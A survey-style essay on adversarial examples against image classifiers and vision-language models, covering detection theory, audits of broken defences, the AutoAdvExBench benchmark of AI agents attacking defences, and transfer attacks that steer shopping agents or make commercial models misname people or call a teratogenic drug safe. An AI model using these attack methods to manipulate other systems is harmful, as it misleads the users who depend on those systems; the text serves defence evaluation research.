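Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general connection between the two tasks. Consider a system that can either label an image or reject it. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every perturbation of size up to ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr uses such a system to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2:

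1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search every image within ε/2 of the input for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the label of that image, or guess if there isn't one.

Suppose the system is robust at 8 steps of colour, and an attacker changes a picture of a dog by up to 4. If the system labels the altered picture, the label must be "dog", because the change is smaller than 8. If the system rejects it, the search is certain to find an image the system accepts, because the original is within 4 steps and the system accepts it.

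The search might find some other image first. That image is at most 4 steps from the input, and the input is at most 4 steps from the original, so the image is at most 8 steps from the original. The system is robust at that distance and has accepted the image, so the label must again be "dog". By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

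The classifier is unusable in practice because it has to search through far too many images. The reverse construction, which turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε, has the same problem. The detector has to search the images within ε/2 of each input and reject the input if any of them is labelled differently.

### Why large detection claims are suspect

Tramèr's construction needs no extra training data, only a lot of computation at inference time. There is little evidence that such computation would make classifiers much more robust, and Tramèr cites signs that a lack of data is the main obstacle. A claim about detection at ε should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about classification at ε/2.

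Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The detection claims were much more likely to be wrong than to reflect an unreported breakthrough in classification, because most of the detectors' inventors had tested only fixed attacks.

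The theorem still leaves room for useful detectors, because halving the allowed perturbation makes classification considerably easier. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without external data kept about 79% accuracy at 4/255, so a detector with 79% at 8/255 would have implied only a classifier as good as the existing one. Certified defences show that detectors can achieve some of this in practice. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and a practical detector had 37% at 8/255. The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two changes of 4 can't add up to more than 8. The usual measure for adversarial patches doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

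### Detection and mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation. An honest trainer gives the attacker a model, and the attacker sends back inputs. In detection, the defender must flag the inputs if the model gets too many wrong. In mitigation, the defender must either flag them or supply mostly correct answers of its own. The attacker can alter inputs by any amount, but everyone has limited computing time and a limited number of examples.

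For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A defender with a detector can return the model's answers along with any alarm. A defender with a mitigator can compare its answers with the model's and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Both conversions are efficient, unlike Tramèr's search. But their mitigator may refuse to answer, so the result doesn't turn a detector into a classifier that always answers.

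The comparison fails for generative tasks, which have many correct outputs, because two good models will usually give different ones. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task of this kind where mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its problems come in levels of difficulty, and the answer to each is a harder problem. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it until the model reaches a problem it can't solve. A defender with a few fresh examples can solve that problem, but no efficient detector can reliably flag it.

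The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows computation on hidden data, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can forge. The task is also highly artificial, so the result doesn't show that detection must fail for image descriptions.

### What false alarms cost

Even a detector that nobody can evade will raise false alarms, and in many systems attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, 100 of them attacked, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of clean images. It will flag 95 attacked images and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one in 100 alarms will be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 clean images.

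Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. It may be acceptable to ask 9,999 people for another photograph, but not to have staff examine every flagged image. Attacks may also be more common. If a tenth of the images were attacked, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Current detectors do worse than the one in this example. At a 1% false alarm rate, the verifier caught 21.5% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, so it would catch about 22 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The version of MirrorCheck with fixed models mostly flagged between 8% and 24% of clean images. At those rates, it would raise at least 80,000 false alarms. It also takes about 15 seconds per image, or 174 days for a million images on one graphics card, although Fares and colleagues cut this to 1.2 seconds with slightly worse detection.

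Accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare. Fares and colleagues report that MirrorCheck's performance improves as the share of clean images rises from 50% to 99.9%, but when 99.9% of images are clean, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

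## The sceptical case: does a defence remove the weakness or hide it?

Many defences looked strong in their inventors' tests and much weaker when someone else attacked them. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and their co-authors, who ran many of the later tests, therefore think researchers should presume a new defence is weak until serious attempts to break it have failed.

In their 2019 guidelines for testing defences, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence works only if no attack can defeat it. Someone who has spent months building a defence will naturally take a failed attack as a sign of robustness rather than of a bug or a masked gradient. Carlini and colleagues therefore want inventors to try as hard as they can to show that their finished defence doesn't work.

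The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the defender is that an attack is much easier to check than a defence. Anyone with the model can confirm in seconds that a perturbed image is within the budget and that the model misclassifies it, but confirming that no such image exists requires a certificate.

Past evaluations also support the presumption. Seven of the nine defences in the 2018 audit relied on masked gradients, and all thirteen in a 2020 study did worse than their inventors had reported. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. But the results are worst for new kinds of defence. The two defences in the 2018 audit that didn't rely on masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the 2020 study deliberately left out several defences built on the same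 idea. Its results therefore don't carry over to the many variants of adversarial training.

### The study of thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences accepted at leading machine-learning conferences and reported on all of them. They say almost all of the defences had adaptive tests, although their own case studies identify three that had none. They sent their findings to the inventors, and every group agreed that their attacks worked except one, which didn't reply.

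These are some of the results on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 2.6/255 for ensemble diversity and 8/255 for the others:

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy, inventors' test | Accuracy, 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest responses in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each predict one bit of a code | 57% | under 5% |
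| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they score the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Checks each answer with a detector for that class | 30% | 11% |
| Mixup inference | Mixes the image with other images and averages the answers | about 57% | 43.9% |

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the original tests were sound, not to reduce every score to zero. For most of the defences, the new score was no better than that of a similar model without the defence. Mixup inference, for example, ran on a network that already had 42.5% robust accuracy without it.

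A defence based on error-correcting codes gives each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions, which is meant to force an attacker to fool several networks at once. In the inventors' test, accuracy fell as the attacker was allowed to change each pixel more, but it was still almost 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is half the brightness range. The inventors took the fall as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy that high at such a large budget was a warning sign of it.

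An accuracy of 40% is impossible at that budget, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. A model that sees only grey squares can't do better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the arithmetic. The code squeezed each network's score into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, and then applied further exponentials and logarithms. Some of these steps cancel mathematically, but computers round the intermediate results. For example, squeezing a score of 20 gives 0.999999998, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, making the slope there zero. The team removed the unnecessary steps and used a loss that compares the scores directly, which brought accuracy below 20%. Aiming the attack at each wrong class in turn, from several random starting points, brought it below 5%.

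Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector, adversarially trained to reject perturbed images of every other class. An ordinary classifier picks a label, and the system accepts it only if that label's detector gives a high enough score. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to withstand their attacks, because the networks were simple and its inventors had designed a sensible adaptive attack against it.

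That attack first made the classifier give a wrong answer, then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. But only the detector for the classifier's answer determines whether the picture is rejected. Suppose the classifier now labels a dog picture "cat", while the horse detector has the highest score. The attack raises the horse detector's score, and the cat detector still rejects the picture.

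Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, made the classifier choose it, raised the output of that class's detector, and repeated this for the other wrong classes. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Using twice as many steps and ten random starts lowered it by only about one more point. They concluded that a much better attack was unlikely, so even sceptics will accept a modest robustness figure without a proof.

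### Five checks

The 2019 guidelines include a long checklist. Carlini and colleagues added each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several published tests. Five of the checks are especially useful for telling whether a defence removes the weakness or hides it.

**One check is to raise the budget until the attack has to succeed.** Accuracy should fall steadily to zero, or to the level of guessing if the attacker can only turn the picture grey. This check would have exposed the error-correcting codes and also Sabre, a defence that processes the image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that the Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. On a speech dataset, the reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68%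 under 20 steps of PGD. A leading security conference had accepted the paper, but GPT-4 spotted both problems when Carlini gave it the checklist and images of the paper.

The cause was one line of code that used BPDA to approximate the gradient of Sabre's processing step, although that step already had a usable gradient. With the line removed, and more attack steps on some models, accuracy fell to 0%. Sabre's inventors then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each one with a similarly small change. In the second version, a rounding step had a slope that pointed away from the adversarial examples. In the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

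Reaching zero accuracy at a large budget doesn't show that the accuracy measured at 8/255 is right, though, because an attack too weak to find a subtle perturbation can still succeed when it is allowed to erase the image.

If accuracy keeps falling when an attack is given more steps, the attack hadn't finished. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity used only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, where it stopped falling. Three random starts gave 7%, and a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, eventually gave 0%. Accuracy can therefore level off because one attack is stuck. If the gradient is exactly zero, as in Sabre's third version, accuracy stays level from the start because the attack never moves.

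One way to check whether a defence hides a weakness is to compare attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. An attacker who has the gradient can ignore it, so attacks that use it should do at least as well. If they do worse, the gradient is probably misleading. The k-winners-take-all defence makes it misleading on purpose. Each layer keeps its strongest responses and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which responses are kept. The loss therefore jumps between small regions of possible images, and the gradient describes only the region the current image is in.

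The inventors tested this defence with perturbations made on a separately trained copy of the model. They considered this the strongest black-box attack, but such attacks are often weak. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random points around each image, and almost no robustness remained.

This check works badly on randomised defences, which also hamper gradient-free attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random numbers and confirming that the attack then succeeds. The tester can then gradually restore the randomness and see how much protection it adds.

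**One check is to run the attack on a model built to be breakable.** This tests the attack instead of the defence, like the unit test that the original attack on the multi-resolution design often failed. A related check removes the parts meant to provide the protection. If the model still looks robust, something else is blocking the attack. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

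A separate script should compare each saved image with the original and confirm that the change is within the budget. This check would have caught the budget error in Zhang and colleagues' first attack on the multi-resolution design. It can also reveal an attack that uses only a fraction of its budget. But it only shows that the successful perturbations are valid, not why the others failed.

Adversarially trained models do well on these checks. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation budget grows. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), attacks with more steps are stronger, black-box attacks are weaker than white-box ones, and adding a gradient-free attack makes little difference.

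The checks are much better at exposing a bad test than at confirming a good one, so a defence can pass most of them and still be weak. The original attack on the class detectors, for example, had the wrong objective. Running more steps or switching to a gradient-free search wouldn't have fixed this, because the attack would still have had the same objective. Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the model of Mądry and colleagues doesn't satisfy every item.

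### What defenders say in reply

Defenders can object that this standard is too strict. Locks are useful even though locksmiths can open them, and a defence might be worth having if it makes an attack take more time or resources. Some evidence from language models supports this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that attackers can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes.

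The argument is reasonable, but the defender then has to measure how much harder the defence makes an attack. One of the thirteen defences was designed to detect altered speech recordings. Tramèr and colleagues got past it every time, and the typical perturbation they needed grew from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536. That increase of about 12% seems too small to justify the defence.

The kind of work a defence creates for attackers also matters. A randomised defence may force the attacker to do more computation for every image. A masked gradient mostly takes an expert some time to get around, and only once, because other attackers can reuse the code. Each successful attack on Sabre required changing a line or two of code.

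Defenders also point out that attackers make mistakes, so attack papers need checking too. Besides that budget error, Carlini's second attack on Sabre used a CIFAR-10 model that Carlini had trained, because the inventors hadn't released theirs. But if attackers publish their perturbed images, a script can quickly find a budget error. The opposite error, an attack that is too weak, is much harder to notice. Faulty gradients made diffusion purifiers look more robust than they were until other researchers rebuilt the attacks.

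Defenders have a better argument in the history of adversarial training. Early versions, trained on a one-step attack, often masked their gradients instead of becoming robust. If researchers had abandoned the idea then, they would have lost the approach that has held up best. Tramèr and colleagues similarly don't claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless, and they found that ME-Net's training on damaged and repaired images had made its network slightly robust.

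This is a good reason to keep working on an idea after its first version fails, but a weak reason to believe the next version's figures before anyone has attacked it. Adversarial training earned its reputation when Mądry and colleagues switched to a stronger attack and invited others to break the result. Presuming that defences are weak didn't prevent this, and it wouldn't prevent any other defence from earning a reputation the same way.

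### Can AI agents do the attacking?

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best attacks on most image defences have been code that a person wrote for that particular defence. Few people do this. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-testing published defences for every ten that proposed new ones. A defence may therefore remain unbroken only because no one has tried to break it.

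*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could take over the work of attacking defences. Each agent received a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and had to return perturbed versions. The agent succeeded if the defended model's accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy.

An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, describes the two sets of defences. They are 51 pieces of real research code and 24 exercises from a self-study course, in which defences from the literature are rewritten to be easy to analyse. In the final results, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the research code. Newer models did best. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research code, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

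Much of the difficulty came from the software. In the March version, the best agent on research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running in a form it could attack. It obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. The researchers had trouble with old code too, and could get the defences from only 46 of 211 suitable papers to run.

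The agents also struggled with masked gradients, and never identified a fix when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction. Finding such a fix is the part of the job that most needs an expert, so software problems alone don't explain the 37%. The benchmark also uses simplified versions of some defences, and Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack isn't a definitive break.

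All these figures are for models from 2025 or earlier. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a score for a newer one, and the benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents would probably score much higher, since they are far better at getting unfamiliar code to work. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

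Attacks by agents are also cheap, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the March version. At similar prices, inventors could attack their own defences before publishing, and outsiders could work through the backlog of untested ones. A defence that relies on experts being scarce would lose most of its value.

Surviving the agents' attacks is stronger evidence that a defence is sound if the agents are good at breaking weak ones. Suppose that 90% of new defences are weak. If agents break 37% of the weak ones and none of the sound ones, a defence that survives still has an 85% chance of being weak. If they break 87% of the weak ones, the chance falls to 54%.

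## Does protection depend on what the attacker knows and who moves last?

The researchers who broke most published defences had the code, the weights and plenty of time. Supporters of simpler defences object that few real attackers have all of these. A seller who wants a shopping assistant to choose their product usually can't tell which model the assistant uses, or whether it compresses photographs before processing them. A defence that fails against a fully informed attacker might still stop most of the attacks a service faces.

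Sceptics reply that attackers can often guess what a defender keeps secret, and may not need to know it, because a perturbation developed on one system can fool another. A company can hide its defence, its model or both, and recent experiments suggest that its protection depends heavily on which of these it hides.

### Hiding the defence

Seip and Hein (2026) studied AI agents that shop by looking at screenshots in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*. The agent sees five suitable products and picks one. The attacker can change only one product's photograph, by up to 8/255, and doesn't know where it will appear on the page or what will appear beside it. Their attack, PRAC, uses the model's weights to find a perturbation that draws the model's attention to that photograph.

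They then compressed the images with JPEG, first against the original perturbations and then against new ones that they had made with an approximation of JPEG built into the attack. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent picked the attacker's product:

| Model | Unaltered photo | PRAC, no defence | JPEG, attacker unaware | JPEG, attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
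| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

Guessing would give 20%, so JPEG compression almost completely stopped the attackers who didn't expect it. Seip and Hein reasonably conclude that it isn't a reliable defence, but the adapted attack was still 30 to 63 points less successful than the attack on an undefended agent. A better adapted attack might close more of that gap.

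In November 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues ran a similar shop test, AgenticPure, on Qwen3-VL-8B in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. The agent had to find a particular product among five, and the attacker altered the photograph of a wrong one. The attacker had a much larger budget of 64/255. People can see changes of that size, but two annotators could still tell what the products were.

They compared JPEG and random noise with a diffusion purifier at two settings, the stronger of which used more noise over most of the page. These are the agent's accuracies on 60 attacked pages:

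| Defence | Attacker knows only the model | Attacker also knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, stronger setting | 89.2% | 80.8% |

With no defence, the agent picked the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 28%. JPEG therefore added only about 12 points even while it was secret, probably because Lin and colleagues designed some of their perturbations to survive the compression and rescaling that websites routinely apply. Once the attacker knew about the defence, the agent lost about four-fifths of its remaining accuracy with JPEG, about a third with the purifier, and about a tenth with the stronger setting. Secrecy therefore mattered more for the defences that needed less computation.

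### How far to trust the purifier's figures

All four figures in the last column are upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them, but the purifier's figures are the least certain. To attack it, one needs a gradient through the denoising network for every part of the altered photograph, with fresh noise each time. Lin and colleagues computed that gradient exactly, but their attack took only 60 steps and averaged two noise draws per step. Li and colleagues had used 200 steps and 20 draws against DiffPure.

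Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart, tested on 20 pages, lowered the main purifier's accuracy from 97.5% to 95.0% and that of a simpler purifier with a single noise level from 95.0% to 80.0%. Both purifiers started far above the 57.5% and 50.8% they scored on all 60 pages, so this check must have used easier pages or only part of the full attack. It therefore doesn't show how low the main figures could go. The stronger setting's 80.8% comes from the shorter attack alone.

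In another check on ten pages, the main purifier kept 70% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and 75% at 24/255. Ten pages are too few to read much into the five-point rise, but the attack may not be using the larger budget well. Accuracy fell to 30% at 128/255. Using eight noise draws per step instead of two made almost no difference, which is some evidence for the purifier.

The purifier is probably better than JPEG against an informed attacker, because the gap between them is so large. It is much less clear whether the stronger setting keeps four-fifths of its accuracy.

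### What the purifier costs when nobody attacks

If informed attackers are as rare as supporters believe, the accuracy a defence loses on ordinary images matters more. Earlier purifiers shrank every input to 256 by 256 pixels, the size the diffusion model in these tests works on. A dog is still recognisable after shrinking, but small print on a label is often lost, and a purifier can't restore it.

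Lin and colleagues measured this on TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in photographs. Shrinking the image before purifying it lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles lowered it by only 4.0 points when they took a vote over 20 purified copies, but by 10.8 points when they averaged the model's scores over four copies. On the shop pages, which have larger pictures and less text to read, shrinking lowered accuracy by 16.5 points and tiling by 3.0.

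Tiling also takes time. The fastest version took about one second to make each purified copy of a shop page, and the original 200-step version took 46 seconds. An agent that looks at a new screenshot after every click would face this delay each time.

### Guessing the defence

An attacker who doesn't know the defence can prepare for several likely ones. JPEG is an obvious guess because many websites compress uploaded pictures. In another experiment on the text photographs, at 8/255, Lin and colleagues defended the model with JPEG at quality 20, which is very heavy compression. The model kept 66.9% accuracy against perturbations made to survive qualities from 60 to 95, but only 57.1% against those made to survive qualities from 10 to 95. The attacker still didn't know which quality the defender had chosen, only a range that included it.

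Diffusion purifiers come in many designs, so an attacker may find it harder to guess which one a defender uses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attacker needs to know the design. They made perturbations through one simple diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tried them on two blurring filters, JPEG compression and five other diffusion purifiers. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and all the systems had classified the 500 unaltered test images correctly.

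Perturbations made without accounting for a purifier fooled the eight defended systems 16% of the time on average. Those made through the simple purifier succeeded 79% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 58.0% to 96.2%. Against DiffPure, success rose from 6.0% to 63.6%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 80.4%, which includes a system with no purifier.

Switching between purifiers at random would also give little protection here. If the system picked one of these eight with equal probability for each image, the same perturbations would still succeed about 79% of the time. Random switching helps only if the purifiers fail on different perturbations, and these eight mostly failed on the same ones.

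The attacker does have to practise on a good purifier, since perturbations made through a simple blurring filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. The experiment used the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with every purifier, so it tests an attacker who knows the classifier but has to guess the purifier. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier can't explain the transfer by itself, because the perturbations made through the blurring filter were aimed at the same classifier and still transferred badly. That is reasonable, but an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would surely do worse.

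Results for adversarial training suggest that protection depends on whether the attacker has access to the target model. Perturbations made on one of four adversarially trained classifiers fooled the other three 5.8% of the time on average, compared with about 30% when the attacker had the target itself. Keeping the target secret helped much less when the attacker had a closely related model. In a vision-language model with the Sim-CLIP image encoder, perturbations made on the similar FARE encoder succeeded 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for those made on Sim-CLIP itself.

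### Hiding the model

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, which stops an attacker from computing its gradients directly. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested how much this protects commercial vision-language models. They used publicly available image encoders to perturb images, then gave those images to models whose weights and design they had never seen.

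In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took photographs of ten famous people and made nine altered copies of each, one to resemble each of the other people in the encoders' output. This gave 90 pictures. At a budget of 8/255, Grok 4.2 and Llama 4 Maverick failed to name the person shown in 95.6% of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 87.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 84.4%. The models named the person the attacker had chosen less often, in 22% to 54% of cases. Zhang and colleagues left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because these models refuse to identify people.

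Those two models did make mistakes in other tests. When shown altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events, GPT 5.4 called the event fake in 67.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. Five of the six models tested, including these two, said a pictured acne drug known to cause birth defects was safe to take during pregnancy. That picture needed a budget of 32/255 because the models could read the name on the box.

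Text in the image was a more general obstacle to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, apparently because the models could read the article. Altering the whole screenshot worked, but not if the question directed the model to the text. Smaller changes were also much less effective. With changes limited to 4/255, almost none of the attempts to make a model name a chosen person succeeded.

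Commercial models were still vulnerable in October 2026. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used perturbations made on public models to get commercial models to describe things from a picture the attacker chose instead of the picture a person would see. They report that their attack consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks. There are some signs of progress, since *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks on images and text better than small GPT-4.1 models did.

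Hiding the defence as well as the model helps, but attacks are improving in this setting too. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tried several transfer attacks on open models behind DiffPure. An earlier version of the attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded 16.9% of the time. The newest attack succeeded 42.7% of the time against DiffPure and 70.1% against JPEG compression. None of the attacks seems to have used knowledge of these defences.

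### When perturbations don't transfer

PRAC provides the best evidence that hiding a model can help protect it. Seip and Hein made perturbations that each worked on three open models, then tried them on two small commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the attacker's product 25.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the photograph was unaltered. GPT-5.4-nano picked it 17.9% of the time, slightly less often than when the photograph was unaltered.

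Zhang and colleagues may have found such different results for the two attacks because the attacks change different things. PRAC depends on how a particular model distributes its attention. An attack that makes one face look like another only has to change what the picture seems to show, which separately trained image encoders seem to represent in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work with the same pattern, in which pictures made to cause misrecognition transferred more reliably than pictures made to break a model's safety rules. Hiding the model may therefore protect it from some kinds of manipulation and hardly at all from others.

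Keeping a model secret also protects it less if it was trained from a public one. Many companies take an open model and train it further for their own product. Seip and Hein tried PRAC on four such models without using their weights. On three of them, it worked about as well as on the original, within 5 points in every setting. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, the attack's success rate fell from 94.4% to 57.8% in one setting and from 80.8% to 35.0% in another. How much protection secrecy provides seems to depend on how much the extra training changed the model.

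### Who can respond to whom

An attacker with no inside knowledge can often still test a picture on the real service before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a defence that stops 95% of attempts might still fail, because the attacker can test many variants through a private account and post only one that works. If each variant had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 variants would give the attacker a slightly better than even chance of finding one that works. Variants of the same picture probably aren't independent, so the attacker could need many more, but each try takes little effort.

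After a seller posts a perturbed photograph, the service can still add a purifier or replace the model, while the photograph stays the same. The attacker can design a picture to beat the defence running at the time, but the service has the last move against every picture already posted. A later fix helps against a misleading photograph that stays online for months, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent has already bought the wrong watch.

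### Artists who have to move first

Some artists and photographers protect their work by adding a small adversarial perturbation to a picture before publishing it. The perturbation is meant to give poor results to anyone who edits the picture with an image generator or trains one to imitate its style. This reverses the usual roles, because the artist makes the perturbation and the person who wants to use the picture tries to remove it.

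The order of moves is much worse for the artist than for an ordinary attacker. The artist has to choose a perturbation without knowing which tools people will use on the picture, keep it faint enough not to spoil the work, and cannot change it in copies that others have saved. The later user can choose any cleaning method and any generator, including ones that didn't exist when the artist published the picture, and can look at the result and try again.

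Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six protection methods on 2,100 editing tasks. An attacker could remove most of the protection by cleaning a picture before editing it, without the original picture or any knowledge of the protection method. The attacker could then edit the cleaned copy as often as they liked. Cleaning reduced the average squared error between edits of the protected pictures and edits of the unprotected originals by between a half and three-quarters.

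Earlier work summarised by Zhao and colleagues also shows that ordinary image processing can weaken Glaze and Mist, two tools for preventing style imitation, and that software can learn to recognise the patterns left by a particular protection method. Zhao and colleagues note that people can reduce protection without meaning to, by using a different generator from the one it was designed for. This weakens the case that protection is still worthwhile if most people don't bother to remove it.

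Diffusion purification is a fairly weak defence against an attacker who can prepare for it, but it works well as a cleaning tool because the artist usually hasn't. The artist's position is closer to that of the uninformed attackers in the shop test, against whom the purifier kept 87.5% accuracy. Artists could try to design protections that survive purification, and the transfer between purifiers that Wang and colleagues found suggests this might work against some tools. But it would be harder than fooling a classifier, because the perturbation has to spoil a whole edited picture instead of changing one label.

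The evidence about art is less direct. The 2,100 tasks involved portraits of celebrities, objects and animals, and they tested whether people could edit a picture, not whether they could train a model to copy an artist's style.

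## Which alterations must a model withstand, and when do people see them too?

Most of the tests so far limit the attacker in the same way, usually with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Some critics find this limit too narrow, because a real attacker can also tilt a picture, shift its colours or stick a patch on it, and a defence that works at 8/255 may fail against any of these. Others find it too generous, because changing every value by up to 8 steps can sometimes change what a small picture shows, and the model's new answer may then match what people see.

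Both complaints can be right, since the limit measures how far the numbers move, which is only loosely related to what people see.

### How 8/255 became the standard

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, traces the CIFAR-10 standard to Mądry and colleagues. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, describes how it became common practice to test new l-infinity attacks on the group's published models, and warns that some attacks may fit those few models too closely. The l-infinity limit is also convenient, because an attack can enforce it by clipping each colour value separately.

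The limit excludes many changes that people would barely notice. If someone moves a photograph of a striped shirt one pixel to the right, values at the edges of the stripes can change by 200 steps or more. Brightening the whole picture by 10 steps or putting a small sticker in one corner also breaks the limit. The smooth changes that nearly defeated DiffPure weren't bound by the limit either.

Training at 8/255 doesn't prepare a network for these alterations. An l1 budget of 12, for example, lets the attacker move twelve colour values from zero to full brightness, while the attacks used in training at 8/255 move each value by at most 8 steps. That may be why the best adversarially trained network in the ADBM comparison did so badly when the attack switched to l1.

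### Nine kinds of attack

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. No model had trained on all nine. Three attacks limited the l1, l2 or l-infinity size of the change. The other six shifted pixels slightly, bent the image elastically, remapped its colours, altered its JPEG-compressed form in two ways, or limited perceptual distance as measured by LPIPS.

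Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each model with a specialist, a small network trained against the attack in question:

score = 100 × model's accuracy / specialist's accuracy.

A model scores 50 if it keeps 30% accuracy under an attack where the specialist keeps 60%. The best average score over all the attacks was 67.76, but the best score any model got on its own worst attack was 3.30. Since the specialist can't be more than 100% accurate, even that model kept at most 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack, which is less than the 10% that guessing would give.

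The worst case is a harsh test, with l-infinity attacks up to about 25/255 and LPIPS attacks up to 0.5, ten times the limit in the smooth attack on DiffPure. But a score of 3.30 means that the specialist was about 30 times as accurate under the same attack, so the task was still possible. The specialist's task was easier, though, because it had to be prepared for only one attack.

Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to withstand. No model scored above 38.48 against elastic bending or 50.35 against small pixel shifts. Simple rotations and overall changes in hue or brightness were much weaker attacks, so Dai and colleagues left them out of the ranking.

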